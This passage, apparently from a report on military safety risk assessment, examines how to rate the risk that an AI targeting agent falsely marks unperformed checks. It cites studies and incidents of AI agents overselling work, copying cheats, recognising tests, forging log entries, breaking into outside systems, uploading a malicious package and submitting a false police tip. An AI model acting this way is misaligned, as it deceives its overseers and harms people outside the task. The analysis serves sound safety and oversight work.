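In the command post, the officer's approval might have the same effect as the "accepted" label. Suppose the agent makes false marks on 2 percent of nominations when its record is clean, but on 44 percent when it can see an approved false mark. If it can see one for a tenth of its nominations, the overall rate is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.44, or 6.2 percent, which is about 1,130 false marks a year instead of 365. Tests of single agents with empty records would have measured only the 2 percent rate.

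The 44 percent rate probably doesn't carry over to targeting. All the tasks involved programming and a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. When the agents in the networks went on to a second problem, all 3,055 of them followed the rule. Results also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, although Vaid cites another group's finding that an older Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. The doubt about whether agents act independently does carry over. If one agent's false mark makes the next more likely, thousands of trials of isolated agents can't bound the rate for a group.

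### When the model recognizes the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A simulated war with tidy reports and a conveniently placed hospital may look like a test to a model that has read about many tests.

Developers now measure how often models' awareness of being tested affects their choices. For Anthropic's system cards, an investigator reviews transcripts of automated audits, using tools for reading the model's internal activity, and a judge then scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model internally treated the situation as a test and this shaped a real choice. The share of transcripts scoring at least 6 was 43 percent for Claude Mythos 5.2, 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports these figures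 and objects that the system card gives little or no idea how the awareness changed the model's behavior, or even in which direction.

Other work gives some idea of how test awareness affects behavior. In *Agentic Misalignment*, the researchers told Claude to decide, before acting, whether it was in a test. It misbehaved less when it stated that it was in a test than when it stated that the situation was real. This is only a correlation, since whatever made a scenario look real might also have made blackmail more likely. A system card that Ivanov quotes provides stronger evidence. When Anthropic suppressed an internal pattern that represents being tested, the model misbehaved moderately more often, whereas suppressing other patterns or random ones had much smaller effects. Test awareness also complicates the 2025 work by Apollo Research and OpenAI, because the trained models more often reasoned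 that they were in a test, and this awareness itself reduced covert actions. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) concludes that awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

An analyst can roughly correct for an agent's recognizing that it is being tested. Suppose the targeting agent recognized the test in 43 percent of its 3,000 clean trials and always behaved well when it did. Only the other 1,710 trials would be evidence about its behavior in the field. The upper bound on its failure rate would rise from 0.001 to about 0.0018, and the expected number of mishaps from 0.009 to 0.016 a year, which moves the hazard from level C to level B. This correction is reasonable only if the agent's chance of recognizing the test is unrelated to whether the situation tempts it to misbehave. If the agent makes false marks only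 when the drone is far away, and it recognized the test in every such trial, the trials would contain no evidence about how often it makes false marks in the field.

Test results can also be too pessimistic. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in real use at OpenAI. In the tests, agents worked on long tasks and met warnings, restrictions or obstacles. All six models did worse in the tests than in comparable real situations. Telling an agent the correct objective of the test and telling it a wrong one moved its success rate substantially in opposite directions, but telling it only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong objective.

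An agent in a brigade's exercise might guess that the testers are counting finished nominations and skip more checks than it would in a real operation. The analyst can't assume that the real rate is higher than the test rate, or that it is lower. A simple precaution would be to run the same nominations under several descriptions of the exercise and record how much the rate varies. If it varies little, the test rate is easier to believe.

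The opposite mistake, in which a model treats a real situation as a test, is more dangerous for an army. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models gained access to real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 systems installed it. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly called its surroundings a simulation, despite clear evidence that they were real. When researchers reran parts of the episode with stronger hints that the situation was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

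Soldiers often train on the equipment they fight with, so a targeting agent could spend far more time in exercises than in operations. If it misclassified a real battle as another exercise, it might not wait 15 minutes for a picture.

### Rates from real use

Counting behavior in ordinary work avoids staged scenarios. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) did this with about 8,600 real sessions of programming agents, some from a public dataset and the rest from Transluce, the research organization that published the study. A language model judged each session against a detailed rubric. "Overselling" meant making work sound more complete or certain than it was, for example by announcing that a set of tests had been converted when the agent had deleted one it couldn't convert. Some agents falsely claimed that a reviewer had approved their work, which is very nearly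 a false mark.

Severe overselling, meaning overselling that was blatant or had serious consequences, occurred in 1.8 percent of 4,788 public sessions and 0.1 percent of Transluce's own 3,627 sessions, a difference of about 18 times. Both sets of sessions used the same general kind of tool, but the users, tasks and mix of models differed.

System cards can contain much lower figures. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a digest of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic's monitoring found clearly dishonest behavior in fewer than 0.0002 percent of completions (single responses by the model). It also reports that the model took destructive actions in 18 to 25 percent of cases in tests where the testers wrote the opening of its response.

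Each of the three rates measures a kind of dishonesty that could end up in the targeting record. The table combines each rate with the fault tree's invented figures for the officer and the strike. It treats one session as one nomination and assumes the agent needs ten responses per nomination.

| Where the rate comes from | Rate | Mishaps a year at one post | Level | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public programming sessions | 1.8% of sessions | 0.16 | A | High |
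| Transluce's own sessions | 0.1% of sessions | 0.009 | C | High |
| Anthropic's monitoring | Under 0.0002% of completions | Under 0.0002 | D | Serious |

The lowest figure is probably the least suitable. Most responses give a model no occasion to be dishonest, so dividing by all of them lowers the rate. A pipeline that scans a huge volume of text also counts only what it detects, and "clearly dishonest" may well exclude an agent that lost track of which checks it had run. The program should count false marks per check the agent was supposed to make, because the agent can make a false mark only when a check is due.

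None of these sources covers military work. The targeting agent reads grid references, unit abbreviations and patrol reports typed in the dark, under time limits that few programmers face. Nobody knows whether these differences would make false marks more or less common. A model might be more careful when the text mentions hospitals and weapons, or it might lose track of its steps more often because the material is unfamiliar.

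Replaying past work would help with this. OpenAI points out that developers' usual tests include prompts chosen for their difficulty. Its alternative, Deployment Simulation, has the new model continue real conversations from a recent period. These conversations are also harder for models to recognize as tests. According to OpenAI, outside evaluators generally can't run such simulations, because the conversations are private and only the developer has them. In a command post, however, the brigade, not the supplier, would probably have access to the records of past nominations. The brigade could rerun last month's nominations on a new release before installing it. At 50 a day, this gives about 1,500 different cases, enough to detect a rate of 1 in 50 but far too few to establish level D.

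Some evidence suggests that improvement on a good test carries over to real use. After incidents with a model that worked for long periods without supervision, OpenAI paused internal use of the model and built new tests from the failures. Versions that did better on those tests also behaved more safely in real use. This supports using such a test to compare two releases, but it doesn't establish that a 2 percent rate in the test means 2 percent in the field.

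### Incidents as mishap data

Safety engineers search past mishaps for hazards that a new system might share. Where the data represent that system, they also divide the number of mishaps by the exposure to get a rate. Both numbers were available for rollovers of the military's mine-resistant trucks. Engineers can find many hazards in the AI incidents of 2026, but turning those incidents into rates is much harder.

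In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity benchmark broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened from messages and transcripts. OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a shared channel and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the benchmark scored them, and they recognized that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

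The number of agents that joined is fairly clear, but the rate depends on which agents count as exposed. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, so at most a few percent of them joined. About 58 percent of the agents that used the channel joined, as did more than 90 percent of the 533 that had been active there for at least four hours before the attack began. The last figure suggests that joining was close to automatic for agents already in the group, much as Vaid's agents copied a cheat they could see.

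The count of 700 is also doubtful. The agents were in contact and working together, so an engineer would more naturally record a single break-in. One event is very weak evidence for a rate. If OpenAI repeated the same experiments many times, the average number of break-ins per repeat could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.03 to 5.6, a range wider than levels B and C combined.

METR's figures have other limits. Its investigation covered a fixed period ending on 13 July, and excluded earlier unsanctioned channels during training and a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI redacted some quantitative details, and the investigators had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much of the reading. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype that the company never intended to release. A rate for that prototype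 would therefore measure the behavior of a model that a brigade could not buy.

One finding matters a great deal for the targeting agent, even without a rate for it. About 7 percent of the transcripts METR evaluated contained false entries produced by the agents, all small in scale as far as the investigators could tell. The brigade counts false marks by comparing them with the logs, so if the agent can affect the logs, a count of zero doesn't show that there were no false marks.

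The exposure for Anthropic's four incidents is better documented, because the company searched its archives. It first scanned about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have obtained internet access, and found three incidents involving six runs. It later found a fourth incident, then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others as severe. Six runs in 141,000 is about 1 in 23,500, which would be level D as a probability per run. Seven runs in 481 million is about 1 in 69 million, which would be level E, even though the events counted are practically the same.

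The behavior looks rarer in the larger archive mainly because the added transcripts offered little opportunity for it. To test the models in the relevant situation, Anthropic built an exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 were willing to do so in roughly 30 percent, but always after stating that the environment was simulated. Tests before release had not revealed misalignment this severe because none had combined mixed signs of whether the environment was real with a task that had no legitimate solution.

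Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes milder events, some on US government websites. The company sorts them into four categories: running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, getting around a restriction on data, and using link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool. It judged the real-world impact minimal and said these were the cases it had identified so far, so any count would be a minimum. To measure exposure, an analyst would want the number of sessions in which Claude had access to live websites and encountered a restriction.

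A related case shows that such a count can easily miss events. On 18 July, while working through example tasks on randomly chosen webpages, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. The police learned of it only in October, when Anthropic told them, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Truck rollovers get recorded because people see the wreck, but a form containing a false statement may look like any other form. The same would be true of a false mark on a nomination that happened to be correct.

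METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and to have the most serious ones investigated in depth, ideally by independent researchers. The Decoder reports that METR had already documented dozens more incidents across all the major companies. A hazard analyst would learn more from a log that also recorded how often agents had the opportunity to misbehave than from a longer list of incidents.

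### Counting blocked tasks

In many of these cases, something blocked the legitimate way to finish the task. Agents on OpenAI's benchmark usually started looking for ways to cheat after a flaw in the benchmark gave them an impossible task. In one of Anthropic's incidents, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its exercise. According to Fortune, Anthropic calls most of the October behaviors "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. Vaid's faulty test and the blackmail scenario deliberately put models in a similar position.

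This pattern comes from cases that people noticed or designed, and false reports surely occur on easy tasks too. But it gives the analyst a way to use tests that provoke bad behavior, by splitting the rate of false marks into two factors: the share of nominations that the agent can't complete properly, and the rate of false marks on those nominations. The brigade can find the share in its own logs by counting how often the picture would arrive after the deadline or the no-strike list did not respond. A propensity test made up entirely of blocked nominations can supply the second factor.

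Suppose 1 nomination in 20 is blocked and the agent makes a false mark on 30 percent of those. The 30 percent figure comes from Anthropic's exercise and is used only for illustration. The agent would then make false marks on 1.5 percent of all nominations, which means about 274 false marks and 0.14 wrongful fatal strikes a year. That rate is level A. False marks on ordinary nominations would add to these totals, and the brigade would have to test for those separately.

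The split also shows why the share of blocked nominations needs watching after the system enters service. If the enemy jammed the drone's video link and blocked half of all nominations, the same agent would make about 2,700 false marks a year, and the expected number of wrongful fatal strikes would rise to about 1.4.

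## Choosing a probability level by judgment

Until the brigade runs its own trials, the only rates available to its analyst are published ones that fit the targeting agent poorly, but the analyst must still enter a probability letter in the hazard record. MIL-STD-882E lets the analyst choose the letter by judgment. When frequency or rate data are absent, the Department of Defense considers it "necessary and appropriate" to rely on the verbal descriptions of the levels.

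### What the wording permits

MIL-STD-882 gives the analyst a lot of freedom in choosing a probability level. Its mandatory rules for assessing risk don't require a second opinion, a range or a statement of confidence. One person can read the descriptions of the levels, decide that "unlikely but possible" seems right, and enter level D.

Judgment is only a fallback for when data can't be obtained, though, and if 3,000 simulated nominations cost $300, a program can hardly claim it had no way to get data on false marks. Judgment is easier to defend for questions that can't be settled by simulation, such as how closely the simulated nominations resemble real ones.

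The verbal descriptions also tend to produce lower ratings than the example numbers in Appendix A. Suppose an analyst believes that a command post has a 1 in 200 chance of a wrongful fatal strike over the whole time it uses the agent. Most people would call that unlikely but possible, which matches the description of Remote and makes it a Serious risk. For the same exposure, the numerical bands make it Occasional and a High risk, although few people would describe a 1 in 200 chance as "likely to happen at some point", as the description of Occasional requires. Because the bands are optional, a program could get a lower rating by using only the verbal descriptions.

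### Two ratings of one hazard

Two competent analysts could disagree widely about the targeting agent. Both columns below use invented figures and 18,250 nominations a year.

| Judgment | Cautious analyst | Confident analyst |
|---|---|---|
| The agent makes a false mark | 1 nomination in 50 | 1 nomination in 10,000 |
| The officer misses it | 9 times in 10 | 1 time in 100 |
| The strike kills someone it should not | 1 time in 20 | 1 time in 20 |
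| Wrongful fatal strikes a year | About 16 | About 0.0009 |
| Code and risk | 1A, High | 1D, Serious |

The analysts' final estimates differ by a factor of 18,000, although they agree about the severity and the last step. Neither estimate is absurd, since the cautious analyst could cite the 1.8 percent of public programming sessions with severe overselling, and the confident one could cite the much lower rate that Anthropic's monitoring found. The confident analyst could easily go further and describe one mishap in 1,100 years as so unlikely that one may assume it will not happen, which would make the code 1E and the risk Medium.

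Research on how people estimate risk gives reason to distrust a confident rating. *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA* (Leveson, 2019) draws on such research by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. People often judge how likely an event is by how easily they can think of a way for it to happen, and they may stop looking once they have found one cause. An analyst who can't imagine why a well-tested model would skip a check may conclude that it won't.

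Leveson cites the official risk assessment of an upgraded Black Hawk helicopter, which rated the loss of displayed flight information as Catastrophic but Improbable. The only mitigations it considered were duplicate hardware and rigorous software development. It also gave the loss of external communications a relatively low likelihood, even though lost communication had contributed to a 1994 accident in which American fighters shot down two Black Hawks. Within two months of entering service, a naval vessel collided with a nuclear submarine in a way that resembled a scenario from an STPA that the program had ignored. Leveson calls this evidence anecdotal, and it comes from comparisons with a method Leveson helped create, so it can't establish how often such judgments fail.

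### Asking several experts

Structured expert elicitation can make the judgment less dependent on one person. Several experts separately give a low, best and high estimate of the probability of each step in the fault tree. They then see one another's reasons and may revise their estimates before the program combines them. Some versions give more weight to experts who do well on test questions with known answers.

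The brigade could take its test questions from its own logs, such as how many of last month's nominations came while the no-strike list was not responding. An expert whose 90 percent ranges contained the right answer only half the time would be overconfident and should get less weight.

The rule for combining the experts' estimates can change the probability level. Suppose one expert puts the rate of false marks at 1 in 50 and two others put it at 1 in 10,000. The ordinary average is about 1 in 150. The geometric average, which is the cube root of the three estimates multiplied together, is about 1 in 1,700. If the officer misses 1 false mark in 100, the ordinary average leads to level B and the geometric average to level C. For a Catastrophic mishap, the risk is High at both levels, but for a Critical one it is High at level B and Serious at level C. The program should therefore choose the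 rule before it sees any estimates.

Elicitation works best when experts get regular feedback on their estimates. An artillery officer has seen many colleagues check forms under pressure and may have a fair idea of how often they miss errors. Nobody has comparable experience with a model that came out last week. Five experts who have all read the same system card could also agree closely and still be wrong.

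### Combining a belief with clean trials

A clean test should reassure an analyst more if there was already good reason to trust the agent. In Bayesian inference, the analyst accounts for this by stating a prior, which is a belief about the agent's rate before the test, and then updating it according to how probable the result would be at each possible rate. But a full prior assigns a probability to every possible rate, and nobody could honestly do that for false marks.

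Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less. The analyst states only the beliefs that the evidence supports and assumes the worst about everything else. According to *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), the resulting prior gives the lowest confidence after the test of any prior that fits the stated beliefs.

Suppose the analyst's only stated belief is a 50 percent chance that the agent makes a false mark on at most 1 nomination in 100,000, perhaps because of how an earlier release behaved. The program wants to know whether the rate is at most 1 in 1,000, and the engineers run 3,000 independent trials without a false mark. The calculation has four steps:

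1. Imagine 1,000 possible agents. The stated belief makes 500 of them good, with a rate of at most 1 in 100,000. The worst case puts them all at exactly that rate.
2. The analyst has said nothing about the other 500. The worst case puts them just above 1 in 1,000, because an agent barely over the limit is the hardest to catch. An agent with a rate of 1 in 50 would almost never get through the test.
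3. About 485 of the good agents and 25 of the bad ones would produce a clean test.
4. Of those 510 agents, 485 are good, so the analyst's confidence rises from 50 to 95 percent.

In general, if the analyst has confidence *θ* that the rate is at most *ε*, then after *n* clean trials the confidence that it is at most some higher limit *b* is at least

*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *b*)ⁿ]

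An analyst who started at 10 percent would reach 68 percent after the same test, and one who started at 90 percent would reach 99 percent. They would disagree by much less than before, and anyone reading the record could see how much the test had changed each estimate.

A rate of 1 in 1,000 supports only level C. Level D requires about 1 in 9,000. Running 3,000 clean trials would raise the first analyst's confidence in that limit only from 50 to 57 percent, because most agents just over the limit would also pass. An analyst with evidence for more detailed beliefs can do better. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) explains that the conservative answer approaches the ordinary Bayesian one as the analyst specifies more of the prior.

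The example assumes independent trials. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) drops that assumption and finds that, when the evidence is weak, more clean runs can *lower* a conservative analyst's confidence.

Suppose the test scenarios are so alike that a bad agent would fail either all of them or none, and would pass a test of any length 999 times in 1,000. A good agent whose trials are independent has a small chance of failing each one, so a very long clean run is more likely to come from the bad agent. The first analyst's confidence would fall to just under 50 percent after 3,000 clean trials and to 27 percent after 100,000. To avoid this, the brigade needs evidence that its scenarios differ, which more runs of the same ones can't provide.

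### Adding up the whole risk

Probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers use for nuclear plants and spacecraft, combines many rates, unlike conservative Bayesian inference, which deals with one at a time. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (Gutfraind and Bier, 2025) gives its basic formula. Analysts list every harmful event, multiply each one's yearly frequency by its consequence, and add up the results.

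*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) proposes that analysts trace the pathways from a hazard to its harm and make structured estimates of likelihood and severity along the way, including for harm to society. The paper acknowledges that AI systems are hard to assess this way because they adapt to new contexts and are difficult to inspect. It argues that structured estimates still allow some reasoned analysis, even under great uncertainty.

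Gutfraind and Bier consider the method impractical for systems built on language models. They argue that it is useful when people know which outcomes they fear and mainly need to estimate the probabilities, but much harder to apply when nobody can list the possible outcomes or when an adversary adapts to the defenses. The total leaves out any event that nobody has listed, even a very dangerous one.

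The method should work for the false mark, because the brigade knows the outcome it fears and every step toward it. But a total for the whole command post would be misleading if it left out undiscovered tendencies, and a precise figure would make the omission easy to forget.

### What "very low" means in a developer's report

An analyst might prefer to borrow the judgment of the people who built the model. Anthropic publishes reports on the risk that its models will act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe, which it calls sabotage risk. It has expressed its conclusions in words:

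- In October 2025, Anthropic described the risk from Claude Opus 4 as "very low, but not completely negligible".
- In its report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used nearly the same phrase, "very low but not negligible".
- For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic called the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models".
- After its August 2026 report, Anthropic described the risk of catastrophic harm as "low rather than very low", because incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain.

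"Very low but not negligible" seems closest to Remote, because Improbable is for events that one may assume will not happen, which is roughly what "negligible" means. For a Catastrophic outcome, Remote gives the code 1D and a Serious risk, which sounds worse than "very low". But the phrase could also describe a chance of 1 in 100, which the example bands would class as Probable, making the risk High. "Low" is at least as vague, and it is easy to confuse with "very low". In June 2026, Anthropic corrected the summary of a system card that gave the risk as "low" when the body gave it as "very low".

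Verbal probability levels are also hard to combine. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* concludes that severe and widespread misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely". It bases this on four claims, two worded as "unlikely" and two only as "somewhat unlikely". Several modest arguments can add up to a strong one if they are independent. But *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a blog post analyzing the report, points out that many of the report's claims assume that models can't easily misbehave without detection. If that assumption is wrong, the arguments that rely on it fail together. The post also calls many of the arguments "hand-wavy", though it welcomes the attempt to set them out formally.

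Outside reviews help somewhat. METR (2026) agreed with the rating for Opus 4.6 but found several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. Its confidence depended partly on the model having already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses the August report using only the report itself, and describes itself as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication but made no redactions.

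The main reason not to copy these ratings into the brigade's record is that they rate a different event. Anthropic has in mind catastrophes far larger than a strike that kills a family. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of 43 test runs by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and the model's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. A rate of 21 percent in those tests is compatible with a "low" risk of catastrophe, but a brigade that read "low" as a description of the model's general behavior would be badly misled.

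### How the matrix can mislead

Even when the probability level is well chosen, the risk matrix can produce a poor result. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) lists an earlier edition of the standard, 882C, among the documents that popularized risk matrices, and notes that little research had rigorously tested whether they improve decisions. Its main criticism is that a matrix can rank a smaller risk above a larger one, as happened in the invented example of the mistaken strike and the war.

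Risks in different severity categories can also be ranked in the wrong order. Suppose the brigade compares two drones, one worth $900,000 with a 9 in 1,000 chance of crashing over a year, and the other worth $1 million with a 1 in 1,000 chance. Both crashes are Occasional. The first is Marginal, so its code is 3C and its risk is Medium, while the second is Critical, so its code is 2C and its risk is Serious. Yet the expected loss is $8,100 for the first drone and only $1,000 for the second, so a manager who spent money on the Serious risk first would be addressing the smaller expected loss.

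Here the more severe accident is also the less likely one. Cox found that when severity and frequency are negatively correlated in this way, a matrix can be "worse than useless", leading to worse decisions than chance. This pattern is common in safety work, since many of the worst accidents are rare.

The matrix also hides differences within a level, such as the thousandfold range within Remote. A second problem is that the code 1D looks the same whether it came from 27,000 clean trials or a short conversation. For a disposition, the second problem is probably more serious. Two causes of the same mishap can't swap ranks as the drones did, because a higher probability never gets a lower level, but the record still doesn't show how little the analyst knew.

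The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* advises against using a matrix as the only technique for complex or high-consequence issues, but allows using one to identify high-consequence issues that need a closer look. The targeting agent would be both complex and high-consequence.

### Recording that the probability is unknown

Carlucci and colleagues refused to estimate a probability for loss of control, and Leveson objects to "making up probabilities" for software and human behavior. Entering "unknown" would be more honest than inventing a level D, and would show the program manager that someone needs to collect evidence.

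The standard has no level for an unknown probability, and the program still has to decide whether to field the agent. If it fields the agent without assigning a level, it has in effect treated the risk as tolerable. A manager also can't compare a hazard that has no probability level with the other hazards that need money.

The record can give a probability letter and also state how uncertain it is. For example, the brigade could add a field that reads "1A by judgment, plausible range 1A to 1D, no test data". Choosing the letter at the cautious end of the range fits Appendix B's advice to assess insufficient evidence as risk. It also gives the same result as setting the unknown event's probability to 1 in the fault tree.

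*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a framework for assurance cases from the Pentagon's AI office and its partners, takes a similar view. It uses the standard's definition of risk but calls for the decision to also cover "the risks related to the understanding of risks." If a cautious default gives every untested model a 1A, however, managers may stop taking the code seriously. The range and the stated basis would at least let them distinguish an untested model from one that had failed its tests.

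### Leaving the model's probability out

A program could also stop trying to estimate how often the model misbehaves and rate the safeguards around it. Leveson proposes basing likelihood on the strength of the controls, and suggests four ranks, from strongest to weakest:

1. The design can eliminate the cause, with high assurance.
2. The design can make the cause less common or keep it under control.
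3. The system or its operators can detect the cause and limit the harm.
4. Only training and procedures are available.

The targeting agent is in the fourth rank if the officer has instructions to be careful with the agent's marks, and in the first or second if ordinary software sets the mark from logs that the agent can't edit. Its rank doesn't depend on whether the agent would skip one check in fifty or one in a million. *A System Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis* (2021), a thesis that Leveson supervised at MIT, develops this idea into an alternative to the MIL-STD-882E matrix that replaces probability with the effectiveness of mitigation. A program would need approval to use such a matrix as a tailored version of the original.

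Gutfraind and Bier recommend a wider range of strategies that don't need probabilities, such as layered defenses and systems that go into a safe state when something unusual happens. They draw on a catalog of more than 100 strategies from engineering, medicine and other fields. In a separate study that applied the catalog to the problem of a deployed language-model system making up answers, 15 percent of the strategies were judged highly promising and new to the problem. That figure doesn't measure how much the strategies reduced the errors.

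A safeguard that doesn't rely on the model behaving well is attractive for dispositions because it still works after the supplier replaces the model, or if the model behaved well in tests only because it recognized them. It can also make the rest of the rating easier. Once the safeguard blocks false marks, the main cause left in the invented fault tree is the database outage, which has a documented rate and would make the code 1D. That code still depends on the officer's miss rate and on the new software working.

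A strong safeguard can do serious harm. If the picture or the list is unavailable for 1 nomination in 20, the software would withhold the mark from about 900 nominations a year. Some of those would be real enemy guns that kept firing while the officer waited, and a rating of the agent's false marks would not include the soldiers those guns killed. A strong safeguard may also guard against something the model would almost never do, and nobody can tell that from a ranking of controls. Leveson's approach still depends on the plausible judgment that stronger controls make a mishap less likely. Gutfraind and Bier accept that estimated frequencies may lead to more cost-effective measures once data exist. The brigade could start collecting such data as soon as the safeguard was in place. The agent would record which checks it believes it has made, and the brigade would compare those claims with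 the logs without showing the claims to the officer.

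## Reducing the risk, accepting it and reopening the decision

The hazard record for the brigade's targeting agent will probably start at 1A, a High risk, whether the brigade tests the agent or rates it by judgment. Under MIL-STD-882E, this initial rating stays in the record as a fixed baseline. The program adds a target risk, the level it expects its planned measures to achieve. An official must accept whatever risk remains before the agent goes into use.

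### The order of preference

The Department of Defense ranks mitigation measures from most to least effective. A program should always aim to eliminate the hazard and move down the list only when the more effective measures aren't feasible or don't reduce the risk enough. The examples for the targeting agent are invented.

| Order of preference | What the brigade could do | What could still go wrong |
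|---|---|---|
| Eliminate the hazard by choosing another design | Have ordinary software set the "verified" mark | The software reads a blank from the database as "no conflict" |
| Alter the design to lower severity or probability | Have the supplier retrain the model, or remove permissions the agent doesn't need | The retrained model still makes some false marks |
| Add engineered features or devices | Let the agent set the mark, but have separate software hold back any nomination whose log lacks a check | The separate software misses one |
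| Provide warnings | Show a red banner when the log contains no fresh picture | The officer dismisses the banner |
| Use signs, procedures, training and protective equipment | Teach officers about false marks and order them to ask for evidence | A tired officer skips the step |

If ordinary software makes the mark, the agent can no longer make a false one. To close the whole record at level F, the program also has to deal with every other way a wrongly marked nomination could reach the officer. The software would have to treat a blank result from the database as a failed query. The agent could also still claim in the evidence section of the form, which it writes, that it checked the list, and an officer might treat that claim as if it were the mark. A cleaner design would drop the mark and show the officer the query result and the time-stamped picture. No nomination could then be wrongly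 marked, but the program would need a new record to cover an officer approving a nomination without looking at either.

A line in the agent's instructions, such as "never mark a check that you have not run", is harder to classify, but it seems safer to treat it like a written procedure for a person. A program might call it a design alteration because it changes the model's input. But nothing enforces the line, and direct orders not to misbehave often failed in the blackmail experiments.

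Nearly all of the improvement has to come from lower probability, because a shell fired at the wrong place can kill someone however the agent works. Similarly, the Department of the Air Force states in its May 2026 safety rules for the Arnold Engineering Development Complex, a test center, that mitigation measures can't usually lower severity by more than one level.

### How far each measure lowers the rating

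Suppose the agent falsely marks 1 nomination in 50, and the other figures come from the fault tree, including its database outages. The table shows the expected number of wrongful fatal strikes at one command post.

| Measure | Mishaps a year | Code | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18 | 1A | High |
| Retraining makes false marks 100 times rarer | 0.0027 | 1C | High |
| Separate software catches all but 1 in 1,000 of the agent's false marks | 0.0011 | 1C | High |
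| The same software also catches all but 1 in 1,000 of the errors from outages | 0.00018 | 1D | Serious |
| Ordinary software sets the mark but still misreads outages | 0.0009 | 1D | Serious |

Retraining leaves the risk High even if it brings a hundredfold improvement. The separate software also leaves it High unless it covers outages, which a team worried only about the model could easily forget to cover. All these figures assume an officer who misses 1 false mark in 100. With a trusting officer who misses 9 in 10, even the software that covers outages would leave 0.016 mishaps a year, which is level B.

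No amount of retraining can justify level F, which is for eliminated hazards. A retrained model may be less likely to make a false mark, but it can still make one, and a test that finds none only puts an upper limit on the rate. The standard's rule that training can't achieve level F refers to training people, but retraining a model has the same limitation because the hazard remains.

Removing a permission can justify level F for a hazard that depends on it. If the agent has no way to command the drone, it can't steer the drone into a helicopter, even if the next release of the model behaves differently. However, someone else then has to direct the drone.

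For Catastrophic and Critical hazards, the standard advises against relying only on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. In the targeting case, the fault tree already includes the officer, and the miss rate of 1 in 100 assumes the officer is careful. Ordering the officer to be careful might make that rate more believable, but it wouldn't add another safeguard.

The Arnold rules are stricter and don't allow procedures and training as the only control for any hazard. They put the probability of human error in safety-critical work between 0.001 and 0.1, so a program that relies on human action as a main mitigation can't claim a probability level below C. Under such a rule, training the officers could never reduce the risk of a false mark to Serious, which requires level D.

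### Proof that a measure works

Verifying that a measure is in place and works is much easier for a removed permission than for a retrained model.

Suppose the brigade takes away the agent's permission to edit the no-strike list. An engineer can check this by inspecting the access settings, then trying to change an entry from the agent's account. A few blocked attempts are nearly conclusive, because access control is ordinary software that normally produces the same result every time. The engineer also has to look for indirect routes, such as a shared account or another tool that can edit the list for the agent. Once those are closed, the evidence doesn't depend on how the model behaves, so it remains valid when the supplier replaces the model.

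The brigade can confirm that it received a retrained model, but the evidence that the new release is better is a lower rate of false marks in testing. If the old release made 60 false marks in 3,000 trials and the new one made 30 in as many trials, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If the old rate was only 1 in 1,000 and retraining halved it, the brigade would need 60,000 trials of each release to expect the same counts.

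A lower score can mislead even when the numbers are large. The supplier may have trained the model on situations so similar to the test that the improvement doesn't extend to other situations. The model may also have become better at recognizing tests, as happened when Apollo Research and OpenAI trained models not to take covert actions. And retraining may have strengthened a tendency that the test doesn't measure.

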